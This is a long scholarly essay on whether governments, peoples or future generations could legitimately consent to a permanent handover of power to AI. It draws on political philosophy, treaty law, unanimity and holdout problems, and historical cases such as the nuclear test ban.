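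A direct vote in every country might provide the consent that states cannot give. Locke said that legislatures could not hand their lawmaking power to others, but he thought that a people could choose its own form of government, including a monarchy. He also held that no one can give away more power than they have over themselves, and that people cannot consent to be slaves because they do not have absolute power over their own lives. An AI that nobody could restrain or remove might well count as an absolute ruler in this sense. Locke based this limit partly on his belief that human beings belong to God, so people who do not share that belief may think that voters could authorise what their representatives cannot.

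### Peoples without a state of their own

Universal ratification would count governments that do not represent the people they govern. Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, where most Kurds live, could all ratify a handover to AI without consulting a single Kurdish institution. Universal ratification would also leave out Taiwan's elected government, which could not ratify because most states do not recognise Taiwan.

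The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, sets a different standard, known as free, prior and informed consent. The people concerned must be able to decide without pressure, before the state commits itself, and with an understanding of what the state proposes. States must seek this consent through the people's own representative institutions, so a national parliament in which an indigenous people is a small minority cannot give it on their behalf.

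Under the Declaration, which is not legally binding, states must consult indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before passing laws that may affect them. Governments and lawyers disagree about what follows if indigenous peoples refuse. The wording is firmer on forced relocation and on storing hazardous materials on indigenous land, both of which require consent. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that indigenous peoples do not have a general veto, but that there is a strong presumption against any measure that would significantly and directly affect their lives or territories unless they agree to it. A handover would permanently affect every part of their lives, so the presumption against it would be very strong.

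Many indigenous peoples never agreed to join the state that now represents them, and the state's claim to represent them began when settlers or armies took their land. This is the usual justification for giving a group of a few thousand people a say that a province of ten million does not have, which may otherwise seem unfair. But it may be impossible to get every such people's consent to a handover. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, reject contact with outsiders, whose diseases could kill them, and India forbids anyone to approach. Nobody can inform them about AI, let alone obtain their consent, although India's ratification would legally cover them.

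Courts have occasionally treated a people's consent as separate from that of the state controlling their territory. Morocco holds most of Western Sahara, whose people have never had the vote on self-determination that the UN promised them. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed the annulment of EU decisions approving trade and fisheries agreements with Morocco that covered the territory, because its people had not consented. The EU had held consultations there, but the court ruled that the territory's current inhabitants were not the same as its people, many of whom live elsewhere as refugees. The court accepted that consent could be presumed if an agreement placed no obligations on the people and gave them a specific and substantial benefit. A handover to AI might promise enormous benefits, but it would also place a people under a new ruler, so their consent could not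 be presumed on this basis.

### The reply that no better agent exists

Defenders of state consent can answer all this by asking who else could speak for people. Christiano, who would keep states as the basis of international decisions for now, warns that bypassing them could damage their systems of rights and accountability. He thinks a more centralised global democracy is held back mainly by the amount of information it would need and the difficulty of coordinating so many societies, more than by xenophobia or selfishness. The obvious alternatives also have problems. Campaign groups answer to their members and donors, and someone would have to choose the delegates to a world assembly.

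This reply establishes that states should negotiate any treaty on AI, and that an imperfect agent may be good enough when a decision is urgent. In ordinary law, similarly, a ship's captain who cannot reach the owner of a rotting cargo may sell it, and a surgeon may operate to save an unconscious patient's life. Their authority comes from the emergency and is limited by it, so the surgeon may not sign away the patient's right to refuse future treatment. By the same reasoning, unrepresentative governments could agree to ban superintelligence, which would keep their people safe until the people could decide for themselves, but could not agree to a permanent handover, at least if it was safe to wait.

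The reply leaves open whether anyone has the authority to make such a decision. If an absent owner has given nobody power over her house, her most trustworthy relative still cannot sell it. The reply may also weaken over time, because AI could reduce the obstacles that Christiano describes. Systems able to govern the world could presumably explain a proposal to billions of people in their own languages and record their answers. People would have to trust whoever ran the consultation, but they would at least be asked, whereas their governments can ratify a treaty without asking them.

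## The view that no one alive can authorise a handover

Suppose AI systems consulted every adult on Earth, all of them voted for a handover, and every state ratified it. Nobody could complain that their government had misrepresented their wishes. Several philosophers would still call the decision invalid, because they think some powers do not belong to the people trying to give them away. International law applies a similar idea to treaties.

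### Treaties that are void however many states ratify them

Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. A treaty to bring back slavery would be void even if all 197 states ratified it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm.

The Convention in effect defines a peremptory norm as one that states accept as peremptory, and Italy once complained that this was a tautology. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) explains how to identify one. The rule must belong to general international law, usually as custom. States as a whole must also accept that no agreement can make exceptions to it and that only a later norm of the same rank can change it. Lawyers can look for this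 acceptance in government statements, constitutions, court rulings and UN resolutions. Acceptance by "a very large and representative majority" of states is enough even without unanimity, and a state that has objected from the beginning must still comply.

Consent normally excuses an act that would otherwise wrong a state, but it does not excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. The parties to a void treaty must undo, as far as possible, whatever they did in reliance on it. After a permanent handover to AI, states would no longer have the power to carry out this duty, so a state that objected would have to act early. The International Law Commission recommends that it notify the others in writing and normally give them at least three months to respond, and a contested claim may go to the International Court of Justice. A handover that began on the day of the last ratification could be complete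 before any of this happened.

Peremptory norms also come from states, so states can change them. Universal ratification of a handover treaty probably would not be enough to do so, because a treaty permitting a single act looks like an exception to the old norm, and peremptory norms do not allow exceptions. But if governments, parliaments and courts everywhere came to accept a new norm under which peoples could permanently give up control to AI, the old norm would no longer prohibit a handover. The law therefore cannot establish that no consent could ever authorise a handover, and anyone who believes this also needs a moral argument.

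### Whether a handover would violate self-determination

The Commission lists eight peremptory norms: the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, the basic rules of humanitarian law, and the right of self-determination. A peaceful handover that left everyone safe and comfortable would break few of them. Even the ban on slavery probably would not apply, because the Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery in terms of ownership, and people under a benevolent AI might own houses, change jobs and travel as they liked. The handover would most plausibly violate self-determination, which the two UN human rights covenants of 1966 describe as the right of all peoples to "freely determine their political status".

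The list has less authority than it may seem to. The Commission compiled it from its earlier work without applying its own tests, and did not define what any of the norms covered. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a Völkerrechtsblog commentary on an earlier draft, called the list the Achilles' heel of the study. A 2023 draft resolution of the UN General Assembly only took note of the Commission's conclusions. In its 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories, however, the International Court of Justice described self-determination as a peremptory norm in cases of foreign occupation. It did not decide whether the norm is peremptory in other cases.

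A 1970 General Assembly declaration recognises that a people may become independent, join another state, or adopt "any other political status" that it freely chooses, so a supporter could argue that a people who voted for a handover would be exercising self-determination. But an earlier resolution, adopted in 1960 for colonies and other territories that did not yet govern themselves, attached conditions. If a territory chose free association with another state, its people had to remain free to change their status later, and if it chose full integration, they had to receive equal citizenship and an equal part in government. A permanent handover would leave people unable to reverse their choice and without a part in government.

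If governments ratified a handover without asking their peoples, the treaty would probably conflict with the right to self-determination, and it would be void if that right is a peremptory norm outside cases of occupation. Lawyers would have no real precedent for a handover that every people had freely voted for. The treaty's validity would then depend on whether a people can use its right to self-determination to end that right. Philosophers have long debated the same question about individual liberty.

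### Rousseau and Mill on giving up liberty

Locke denied that people can consent to slavery, partly for religious reasons. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau gave reasons that do not depend on God. He was answering the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had argued that if one man can make himself a slave, a whole people can submit to a king.

Rousseau asked what the people would get in return. He argued that a king lives off his subjects rather than feeding them, and that the peace a king offers may be worth little. "Tranquillity is found also in dungeons", he wrote, and Ulysses' men lived quietly in the Cyclops' cave while they waited to be eaten. He also thought that such a contract was void in itself. It gives one side absolute authority and demands unlimited obedience from the other, so the slave has no rights left to hold the master to any promise. And someone who surrenders his will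 entirely also surrenders moral responsibility for his acts, and nothing could compensate him for that.

The point about payment is a weak objection to a handover to AI, which would not need to live off humans and might make them very rich. The point about promises is a stronger objection, because a treaty could list everything people were to receive, but nobody could make the AI provide it after a permanent handover.

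In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should usually let a person decide how to live, because his choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of this freedom, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

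Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. The law already lets people make other irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney. Mill could answer that a kidney donor closes off one option and keeps the rest. Even on Nozick's view, a right to sell oneself does not include a right to sell anyone else, so a handover would still need the consent of every individual it bound.

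These arguments apply less clearly to a whole people than to one person. A slave obeys orders all day, whereas people might choose their work, beliefs and friends more freely after a handover than they do now. They would lose their share in governing, but in a country of a hundred million voters each person's share is already tiny. Peoples have also given up a separate government without anyone comparing it to slavery. In 1990 East Germany's elected parliament voted to join West Germany, and the East German state ended.

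Rousseau's theory suggests why this was different. In his social contract, each member gives up everything to the community but gains the same power over the others as they gain over him. East Germans likewise became voters in the united Germany. Rousseau denied, however, that a people could submit to a separate sovereign. He thought that a people exists as a political body only through its contract, so submission would destroy it. This is a demanding idea of a people, since the Japanese would presumably still share a language and way of life under an AI government, even if they no longer ruled themselves.

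The argument is in one respect stronger for a people than for a person who sells himself into slavery, because a people that agreed to a handover would bind members not yet born as well as those who agreed.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a good despot "of superhuman mental activity" who managed all the affairs of a passive people, and accepted for the sake of argument that he would govern well. Mill objected that the despot's subjects would have little reason to think about public questions if their thoughts could not affect anything, and that their minds and characters would suffer. This prediction might be wrong about AI. With plenty of leisure and patient AI tutors, people might study politics as they now study chess. The remaining objection is that people lose something by not governing themselves, even when they are well treated and intellectually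 active. Inalienability therefore counts against a benevolent handover mainly for those who value self-government for its own sake.

### The claims of later generations

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He took it to be self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. A usufruct is a right to use property and take its produce without damaging or selling it. Using mortality tables, he estimated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that period. In an 1824 letter to the English reformer John Cartwright, he wrote that a generation may bind itself while its majority is alive, but that the next majority has the same powers and may change any law. He held that only the inherent rights of man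 could not be changed.

French revolutionaries wrote a similar principle into the constitution of 1793. Article 28 of its declaration of rights stated that a people may always change its constitution and that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. Voters approved the constitution that summer, but it never took effect.

Kant came even closer to the case of a handover treaty in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), where he asked whether a church council could swear to keep one doctrine forever. He answered that the contract would be void even if parliaments and "the most solemn treaties" confirmed it, because no age may prevent later ones from correcting its errors and adding to its knowledge. He defined enlightenment as people learning to use their own understanding without another's guidance. A supporter of a handover could object that a good AI would correct errors faster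 than humans do, but under this definition Kant would not count progress an AI made on people's behalf as enlightenment.

Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023), in *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, put the claim in terms of legal rights. They hold that people who do not yet exist, but will, are entitled to all human rights, including self-determination. Several of the principles bear on a handover:

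- A state violates these rights if it enters or remains in agreements that undermine them, or if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten them.
- Those who propose a dangerous course must justify it, and their burden of proof grows as the possible harm becomes harder to remedy.
- Future generations must have effective representation in decisions that may affect their rights, for instance through guardians or reserved seats in parliament.

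The principles are an expert opinion and bind no state, though Maastricht University says more than 75 organisations and individuals have endorsed them. Liebenberg and colleagues present them partly as existing law and partly as its "progressive interpretation and development". A right of self-determination for unborn peoples looks like the latter. If courts accepted that right, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would not be enough, because some of those entitled to decide could not take part.

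Appointing a guardian to consent for the unborn would not clearly solve this. Rousseau argued that a father could set conditions for his young children's safety and well-being, but could not give them away irrevocably. By the same reasoning, a guardian could refuse a permanent handover on behalf of the unborn but could not accept one.

Ordinary treaties also outlive their makers, but later governments can amend or leave them, whereas they could not reverse a permanent handover. Even this power would not have fully satisfied Jefferson, who denied that being able to repeal a law was as good as an expiry date, because factions and private interests can block a repeal that most people want. In his 1790 reply, as published by University of Chicago Press, Madison warned that if all laws lapsed at regular intervals, property would lose its value and the country might slide into anarchy. He thought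 people tacitly assent to the laws they inherit unless they positively dissent. This is a reasonable defence of most laws and treaties, but it fails for a permanent handover, as it does for an autocracy that people cannot resist.

### Irreversible choices, non-identity and the cost of refusing

Madison also argued that the dead may fairly impose burdens on the living. In his reply, reprinted in Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), he pointed out that later generations inherit the land with the improvements earlier ones made, and so owe something in return. He added that a country may borrow to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations. A supporter might describe a handover similarly, as a burdensome step that this generation takes largely for the benefit of its descendants.

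People also make many irreversible choices, such as driving species to extinction and inventing nuclear weapons. If every such choice needed the consent of the unborn, hardly anything would be permissible. Opponents of a handover need a narrower principle, that a generation may change the circumstances in which its successors decide but may not take away their power to decide. Americans who inherited Madison's war debt could still vote on how to pay it, and people born after 1945 can still negotiate about nuclear weapons. This distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a generation that ruined the climate could leave its successors with very few real choices. But a permanent handover would clearly take away their power to decide.

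The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), raises a different difficulty. Each person came from one particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would exist. A handover would affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without it. If these people had good lives, it would be hard to say that the handover had harmed them, because without it they would never have lived.

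Parfit thought that a choice could be wrong even if it made nobody worse off, for example if the people who came to exist had worse lives than others would have had in their place. This does not help opponents of a handover much, since supporters expect life under AI to be better. An example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka helps them more. A couple accept money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not otherwise exist and may find its life worth living, but it can still object to being a slave. People born under an AI government could likewise object that they had no say in it. This objection avoids the non-identity problem because it concerns their rights rather than their welfare, but it will not persuade someone who thinks only welfare matters. The problem does not arise for children already alive at the time of a handover, who would exist either way, and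 about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

Besides delaying cures, refusing a handover could turn out to be as permanent as accepting one, if humans later destroyed themselves in a war that an AI would have prevented. Defenders of the view usually answer that refusal at least lets the next generation choose again. But if no generation may bind its successors, no later generation may authorise a permanent handover either, and it seems odd to preserve an option that nobody may ever use. Defenders can reply that each generation would keep control over everything else and could judge for itself whether the argument against a handover was sound.

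The same argument counts against a permanent ban. A treaty that prohibited a handover, with no way to lift the prohibition, would bind later generations much as Kant's church council wanted to.

### Reversible delegation

The view rules out a permanent handover, whoever consents to it, but allows a good deal of delegation. Kant thought a people might accept a provisional order for a short, definite period if everyone remained free to publish criticisms of it and scholars could submit proposed reforms to the sovereign. On this model, states could let AI systems run a power grid, or even most of a government, for a fixed term.

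Jefferson's preference for expiry dates is useful here because a divided or inattentive public would leave an AI in charge if it kept its powers until people voted to remove them. If those powers lapsed after 19 years, or preferably much sooner, they would return to humans without a vote.

An expiry date would mean little if humans could no longer govern without the AI. They would need control of the hardware, enough people who knew how to do the work, and some way to judge the AI's performance. Rost argues that people cannot judge an agent far more capable than themselves, which suggests that the last would be the hardest. People could also lose skills with each renewal, until they could no longer end a delegation that was still legally temporary. States could check for this by regularly running essential services without the AI, much as hospitals test their backup generators. If a service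 failed the test, they would have to rebuild the human capacity to run it before renewing the AI's mandate.

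## Whether a veto protects states or lets holdouts extort

If a treaty handing the future to AI needs every state's ratification, Tonga can block it just as the United States can. Defenders of unanimity think this protects countries that nobody would otherwise listen to, while critics think it lets any government demand money or other concessions from the rest in exchange for ratifying. Both are possible, and which is more likely depends on why states refuse and what happens while they hold out.

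### Why states hold out

A holdout is a state that withholds consent the others need. It may have one of three motives, or a mixture of them:

- A principled objector thinks the treaty is wrong and would refuse it at any price.
- A state that would lose expects the treaty to leave it worse off, and would agree if the others made up the loss.
- A state that wants a price would gain from the treaty as it stands, but refuses because the others may pay for its signature.

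A veto is meant to protect a state that objects on principle or would be worse off under the agreement, but a state that would gain anyway can also use it to extort more.

Other governments cannot easily tell which kind of holdout they face. Suppose a treaty would cost one state 5 and give the rest a gain of 100. That state would accept a payment of 6, but it has every reason to claim a loss of 40, and only its own officials know the real figure. A state that would gain 5 can make the same claim. If the others pay every claim, more states will report losses, but if they pay none, they may drive away a state whose loss is real. Offering money doesn't reliably identify principled objectors either, because a state that is only bargaining will also turn down the first few offers and probably claim to do so on principle.

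The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that this problem gets worse as a group grows. In their model, every member can veto a project, and no member knows what it is worth to the others. Under fairly general assumptions, the probability that the group goes ahead falls towards zero as its membership rises, even if everyone knows the project is worthwhile overall. Small demands also add up. If each of 197 states asked for 1 per cent of a treaty's gains, their demands would total 197 per cent.

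Bradley and Gulati's *Withdrawing from International Custom* discusses holdouts under customary law, but much of its reasoning applies to treaties. In a small group of similar members who deal with each other constantly, few hold out, because a bad reputation would hurt them. The world's states are numerous and very different, and many have little to do with one another, so reputation probably restrains them less. Bradley and Gulati also describe a right to withdraw as a form of insurance, since a state that can leave a rule later has less reason to block it now. A permanent handover would include no such right, so even governments that were not seeking concessions might refuse it.

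### The chance that all 197 states agree

If each of 197 states decides independently and agrees with probability *p*, the probability that all of them agree is *p*¹⁹⁷.

| Probability that each state agrees | Probability that all 197 agree |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.9965 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 82% |

A treaty that each state is 99 per cent likely to accept will therefore probably fail, with about two refusals on average.

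States do not decide independently. Allies consult each other, and small countries often follow a larger one. If the 197 states decided as ten blocs, each with a 0.99 probability of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would be 90 per cent. But links between states can also make unanimity less likely. A government may refuse because its rival accepted. The remaining signatures also become more valuable as others come in, so the last states to decide can ask the most for theirs.

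The calculation also treats each refusal as final. The Montreal Protocol took 22 years to reach universal membership, and governments that were not ready one year could join later. The 14 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular treaty, but it does show that if states decide independently, unanimity is likely only when each state is almost certain to agree.

### The nuclear test ban

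The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by only 44 named states, but after thirty years it is still not in force. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the list to Russia, China and Britain, which insisted that the treaty bind India, Pakistan and Israel as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, tried to get around holdouts by suggesting that 75 ratifications could be enough if the required states had not all joined after five years. Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan rejected this.

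Ramaker then drew up a list of states that had nuclear reactors and were taking part in the Geneva conference. He worded the criteria to leave out Iraq, because the United States feared that Saddam Hussein would use the threat of not ratifying as leverage. The negotiators recognized this danger in Iraq's case but still gave 44 other states a veto.

India's refusal to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how hard it is to identify a holdout's motive. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, objected that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories and did not commit them to disarm. India also argued that making the treaty depend on its signature put improper pressure on a sovereign state. According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, India proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough to bring the treaty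 into force. This would have removed India's own veto, which a state seeking concessions would hardly want. But India also had an interest in staying free to test nuclear weapons, and it tested them in May 1998. UNIDIR's history treats India's talk of disarmament partly as a distraction from its nuclear ambitions.

When Australia took the test ban treaty to the General Assembly in September 1996, its ambassador said he respected any state's right to act on its own view, but could not accept India's attempt to stop others from acting on theirs (UN General Assembly, *123rd plenary meeting*, 1996). This is a good argument against a veto on a test ban, since India could stay out of the treaty, but it does not work for a handover to AI, because a state that refused would still be subject to it.

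As of October 2026, 188 states have signed the test ban, but it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 named states, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has 179 parties, and Tonga is the latest to join.

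Several of these refusals depend on one another. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia cited America's failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. In AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), the treaty organisation's head, Robert Floyd, says a way is needed for China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. Oxford Research Group's *Reviewing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty at 20* suggests that some of the named states may be holding the treaty hostage to regional disputes.

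The treaty has still done a lot of good. States have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, after more than 2,000 in the previous half-century. But the holdouts have blocked the treaty's short-notice inspections. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive, and inspectors cannot visit the site to check. The lack of inspections would probably weaken a ban on superintelligence even more, because a training run produces no seismic signal.

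### The American Articles of Confederation

The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be amended only if all thirteen state legislatures agreed. In February 1781, shortly before the Articles took effect, Congress asked the states to let it collect a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. It planned to go ahead without any state whose legislature could not meet because of the war. CSAC's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), from a documentary history of the constitution, explains that once the Articles took effect, the request became an amendment that needed the consent of all thirteen states.

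By the autumn of 1782, only Rhode Island had not agreed to the federal duty. It refused that November, Virginia then withdrew its own consent, and the plan collapsed. *Poverty and Peril*, a history of the period, records that Rhode Island argued the duty threatened its liberties and complained that it would fall hardest on trading states. The duty's opponents there did not oppose all federal taxes. According to Small State Big History's *Providence's Merchants Influence State to Ratify U.S. Constitution*, David Howell and the Brown brothers, who had fought the duty, led local support for a federal demand for money in 1785.

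Congress asked again for an import duty in 1783, and this time New York was the last holdout. New York stood to lose a great deal, because it earned a large part of its revenue from duties at its own port. Congress wanted the duty because it had no money, so it could hardly compensate New York.

The 1787 Constitutional Convention dropped the unanimity rule and let nine states put the new constitution into effect. In *Federalist No. 40*, James Madison calls it absurd to subject the fate of twelve states to "the perverseness or corruption of a thirteenth". The Constitution bound only the states that ratified it, so Rhode Island could stay out. It did until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32, days after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

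In the end, the veto reduced the state independence it was meant to protect. *Impost Begat Convention* (2017) quotes the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, who thinks that without the unanimity rule, the framers might have solved their money problems within the old confederation and left the states sovereign. A veto protects a small state only while the others respect the rule, and if a few powerful countries cannot get the last signatures on an AI treaty, they may similarly decide to go ahead without them.

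### The Polish liberum veto

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had already passed. The nobility valued this right, the *liberum veto*, as a guarantee of their freedom. Władysław Siciński was the first to break up a session with it, in 1652. Between 1573 and 1763 parliament met about 150 times, and roughly a third of the sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto.

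Foreign governments found they could paralyse the country by bribing one deputy, which was much cheaper than winning over a majority. In 1768 Russia forced parliament to list the veto among the permanent laws that Russia guaranteed. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

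The comparison between Poland and treaties is loose. One state's refusal to ratify a treaty does not cancel every other treaty, and Poland's great noble families did much to weaken the country in other ways. But unanimity does make it cheap to block a decision by corruption. A company that wanted to prevent a ban on superintelligence would need to win over only one government out of 197, and the largest AI companies have more money than many governments. Someone who wanted to buy a handover would have to pay every unwilling state. The risk of bribery is therefore a much stronger reason against requiring unanimity for a ban than for a handover.

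### Bolivia's objection at Cancún

UN climate conferences decide by consensus because governments have never agreed on voting rules. In Copenhagen in 2009, objections from Bolivia and a few other countries stopped the conference from adopting the accord the largest emitters had negotiated. A year later, in Cancún, Bolivia objected again. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said the text would allow catastrophic warming, perhaps of 4°C. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who was presiding, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one country could not veto what more than 190 others wanted. She noted Bolivia's objection, declared the text adopted and received a standing ovation.

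Bolivia looks like a principled objector, since it asked for deeper cuts in emissions rather than a better deal for itself. Overruling Bolivia did little direct harm, because the text placed few binding duties on anyone. But the episode shows that a consensus rule protects a lone objector only if the chair chooses to apply it strictly.

Requiring ratification for a handover to AI has an important advantage, which is that no chair can ratify a treaty on a state's behalf. If a treaty required only "the consensus of all states", a presiding officer might be able to declare that humanity had agreed while a government was still objecting, as the chair of the 2010 Cancún climate talks did when she declared consensus over Bolivia's objection.

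### Whether bought or coerced consent counts

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. When governments negotiated the Convention in the late 1960s, a group of mostly developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The conference settled on a separate declaration that condemns such pressure but does not void the resulting treaties.

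A state that claims coercion also needs evidence. In its fisheries dispute with Britain, Iceland suggested that it had accepted a 1961 agreement under pressure from the British navy. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1973 that an agreement made under the threat of force is void, but said it could not act on a vague charge without proof.

The law also lets states use aid to buy another state's consent. Under Article 50, a state may invalidate its consent to a treaty if another state bribed its negotiator, but not if the same sum went openly to its treasury as aid.

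Such payments seem to be common. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) studied aid to developing countries that held one of the UN Security Council's two-year temporary seats. American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent on average while it was on the Council, and UN aid rose by 8 per cent. The typical increase in American aid was about $16 million a year, or $45 million in years when the Council was handling major events. Aid fell back once the country left. Kuziemko and Werker measured payments, not votes, so they cannot show that the money changed any decision. But the timing makes it unlikely that donors were simply responding to need. Under a unanimity rule, every poor country would have a veto as valuable as a Council seat until it ratified.

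Governments also use aid as a threat. In November 1990 Yemen voted in the Security Council against authorising war to drive Iraq from Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be the most expensive "no" vote he ever cast, and the United States cancelled about $70 million in aid. In 2010 the United States withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador, which had opposed the Copenhagen accord.

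Philosophers often separate offers from threats by asking whether a proposal improves on what the other party could otherwise expect. New money for a country that would lose from a treaty is an offer, and the country's consent can still be genuine. Cutting off food aid that the country has relied on for years looks more like a threat, although the donor may say it never owed the aid. Christiano's test of fair negotiation would rule out a lot of pressure that the law permits.

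If a handover requires every state's consent, states that would lose from it have good reason to refuse unless they are paid, but critics can then say that the signatures were bought. Paying by a public formula, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does when it covers the extra cost of replacing chemicals, would reduce this problem because a government would gain less by exaggerating its loss or waiting until last to sign. But nobody has a formula for the loss of self-government. The payment would also have to arrive before the handover, because afterwards the state could no longer enforce the deal.

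### Whom a refusal favours

A veto favours the status quo, as Guzman complains, but which side this helps depends on what states are voting on.

| Decision that needs every state | Result if one state refuses | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Banning superintelligence | There is no ban | Those who want to keep building |
| Authorising a handover | Humans formally keep control | Those who want restraint |
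| Lifting a ban | The ban continues | Those who want restraint |
| Renewing a ban that is about to expire | The ban ends | Those who want to keep building |

Extortion also does more harm when states are negotiating a ban than when they are negotiating a handover. While a state holds out for money before joining a ban, the danger grows for everyone. The governments most worried about AI would have to pay the most, and a country with large data centres could charge a high price for stopping. If a state holds out over a handover, the others can try again later. As with Buchanan and Tullock's model, the case for unanimity is therefore stronger for a handover than for a ban.

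Bradley and Gulati report a similar principle from work on constitutions: rules that will be hard to change should also be hard to adopt, especially if they bind future generations. A permanent handover would be the hardest rule to change, so it should need the most demanding vote. But the same principle counts against a ban that a few states can impose and only a unanimous vote can end. Drafters of a ban therefore have to decide at the outset how it would end.

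### How states could agree to relax a ban

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to end a treaty according to its own terms, or at any time if all of them consent. If a ban on superintelligence had no provision for ending it, a single party could keep it in force after all the others had decided it was no longer needed. Under Article 56, a party cannot withdraw from such a treaty either, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it.

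Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for a better way to end such an agreement. He imagines that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He proposes the following:

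1. The cap applies from the start and lasts five years.
2. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for raising it. These must cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. The parties must agree to the conditions. If they cannot do so after five years, they may agree to extend the treaty by two years, or end it.
4. A party can withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

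Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because some will worry more about AI than others, and a new organisation acting alone might be too strict or too lax. He bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the treaty could build a large data centre, which has taken about four months at the fastest. If no outsider could build advanced AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

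The fixed term reverses the effect of Article 54. Under Article 54 alone, the most cautious party can keep the ban in force. Under Finke's plan, extending the cap also takes agreement, so a party that wants to build can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire. The risk is real: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a fixed term, was extended once and expired in 2026. Drafters could instead keep the cap in force until the parties agreed on conditions, but some states would then be less willing to join. Finke also warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break the agreement.

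Finke suggests that if unanimous agreement on the conditions looks too unlikely, the treaty could name a subset of the parties whose agreement would be enough. He does not say which parties. If they were only the United States and China, bargaining would be much simpler, but every other country would lose the protection of a veto. A longer list would bring back some of the test ban's problems, including a fight over which countries to name. The parties could also require a majority of rich countries and a majority of poor ones, as the Montreal Protocol does for tighter limits on chemicals.

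Giving this power to a subset is easier to defend when the decision can be reversed. If the named states raised the cap too soon, the parties could lower it again, unless someone had already built something that humans could not control. A treaty could therefore let a subset raise the cap in small steps, but require every party to ratify before any AI system took over powers that humans could not take back.

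## How well ratification reflects what populations want

A government with no authority to consent for its people might still represent their wishes accurately. Critics who think states cannot consent for their peoples could therefore still treat ratification by all 197 states as evidence that people want the treaty. The strength of that evidence depends on what kinds of governments ratify, how many people each one represents, what procedures they follow, and how often voters disagree with them when asked.

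### The share of humanity living under autocracies

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to assess features of each country's politics, such as press freedom and the fairness of elections. Researchers use indices built from these assessments to sort countries into four types. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025.

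| Type | What it means | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | As above, with courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, and equality before the law | 31 | 7% |

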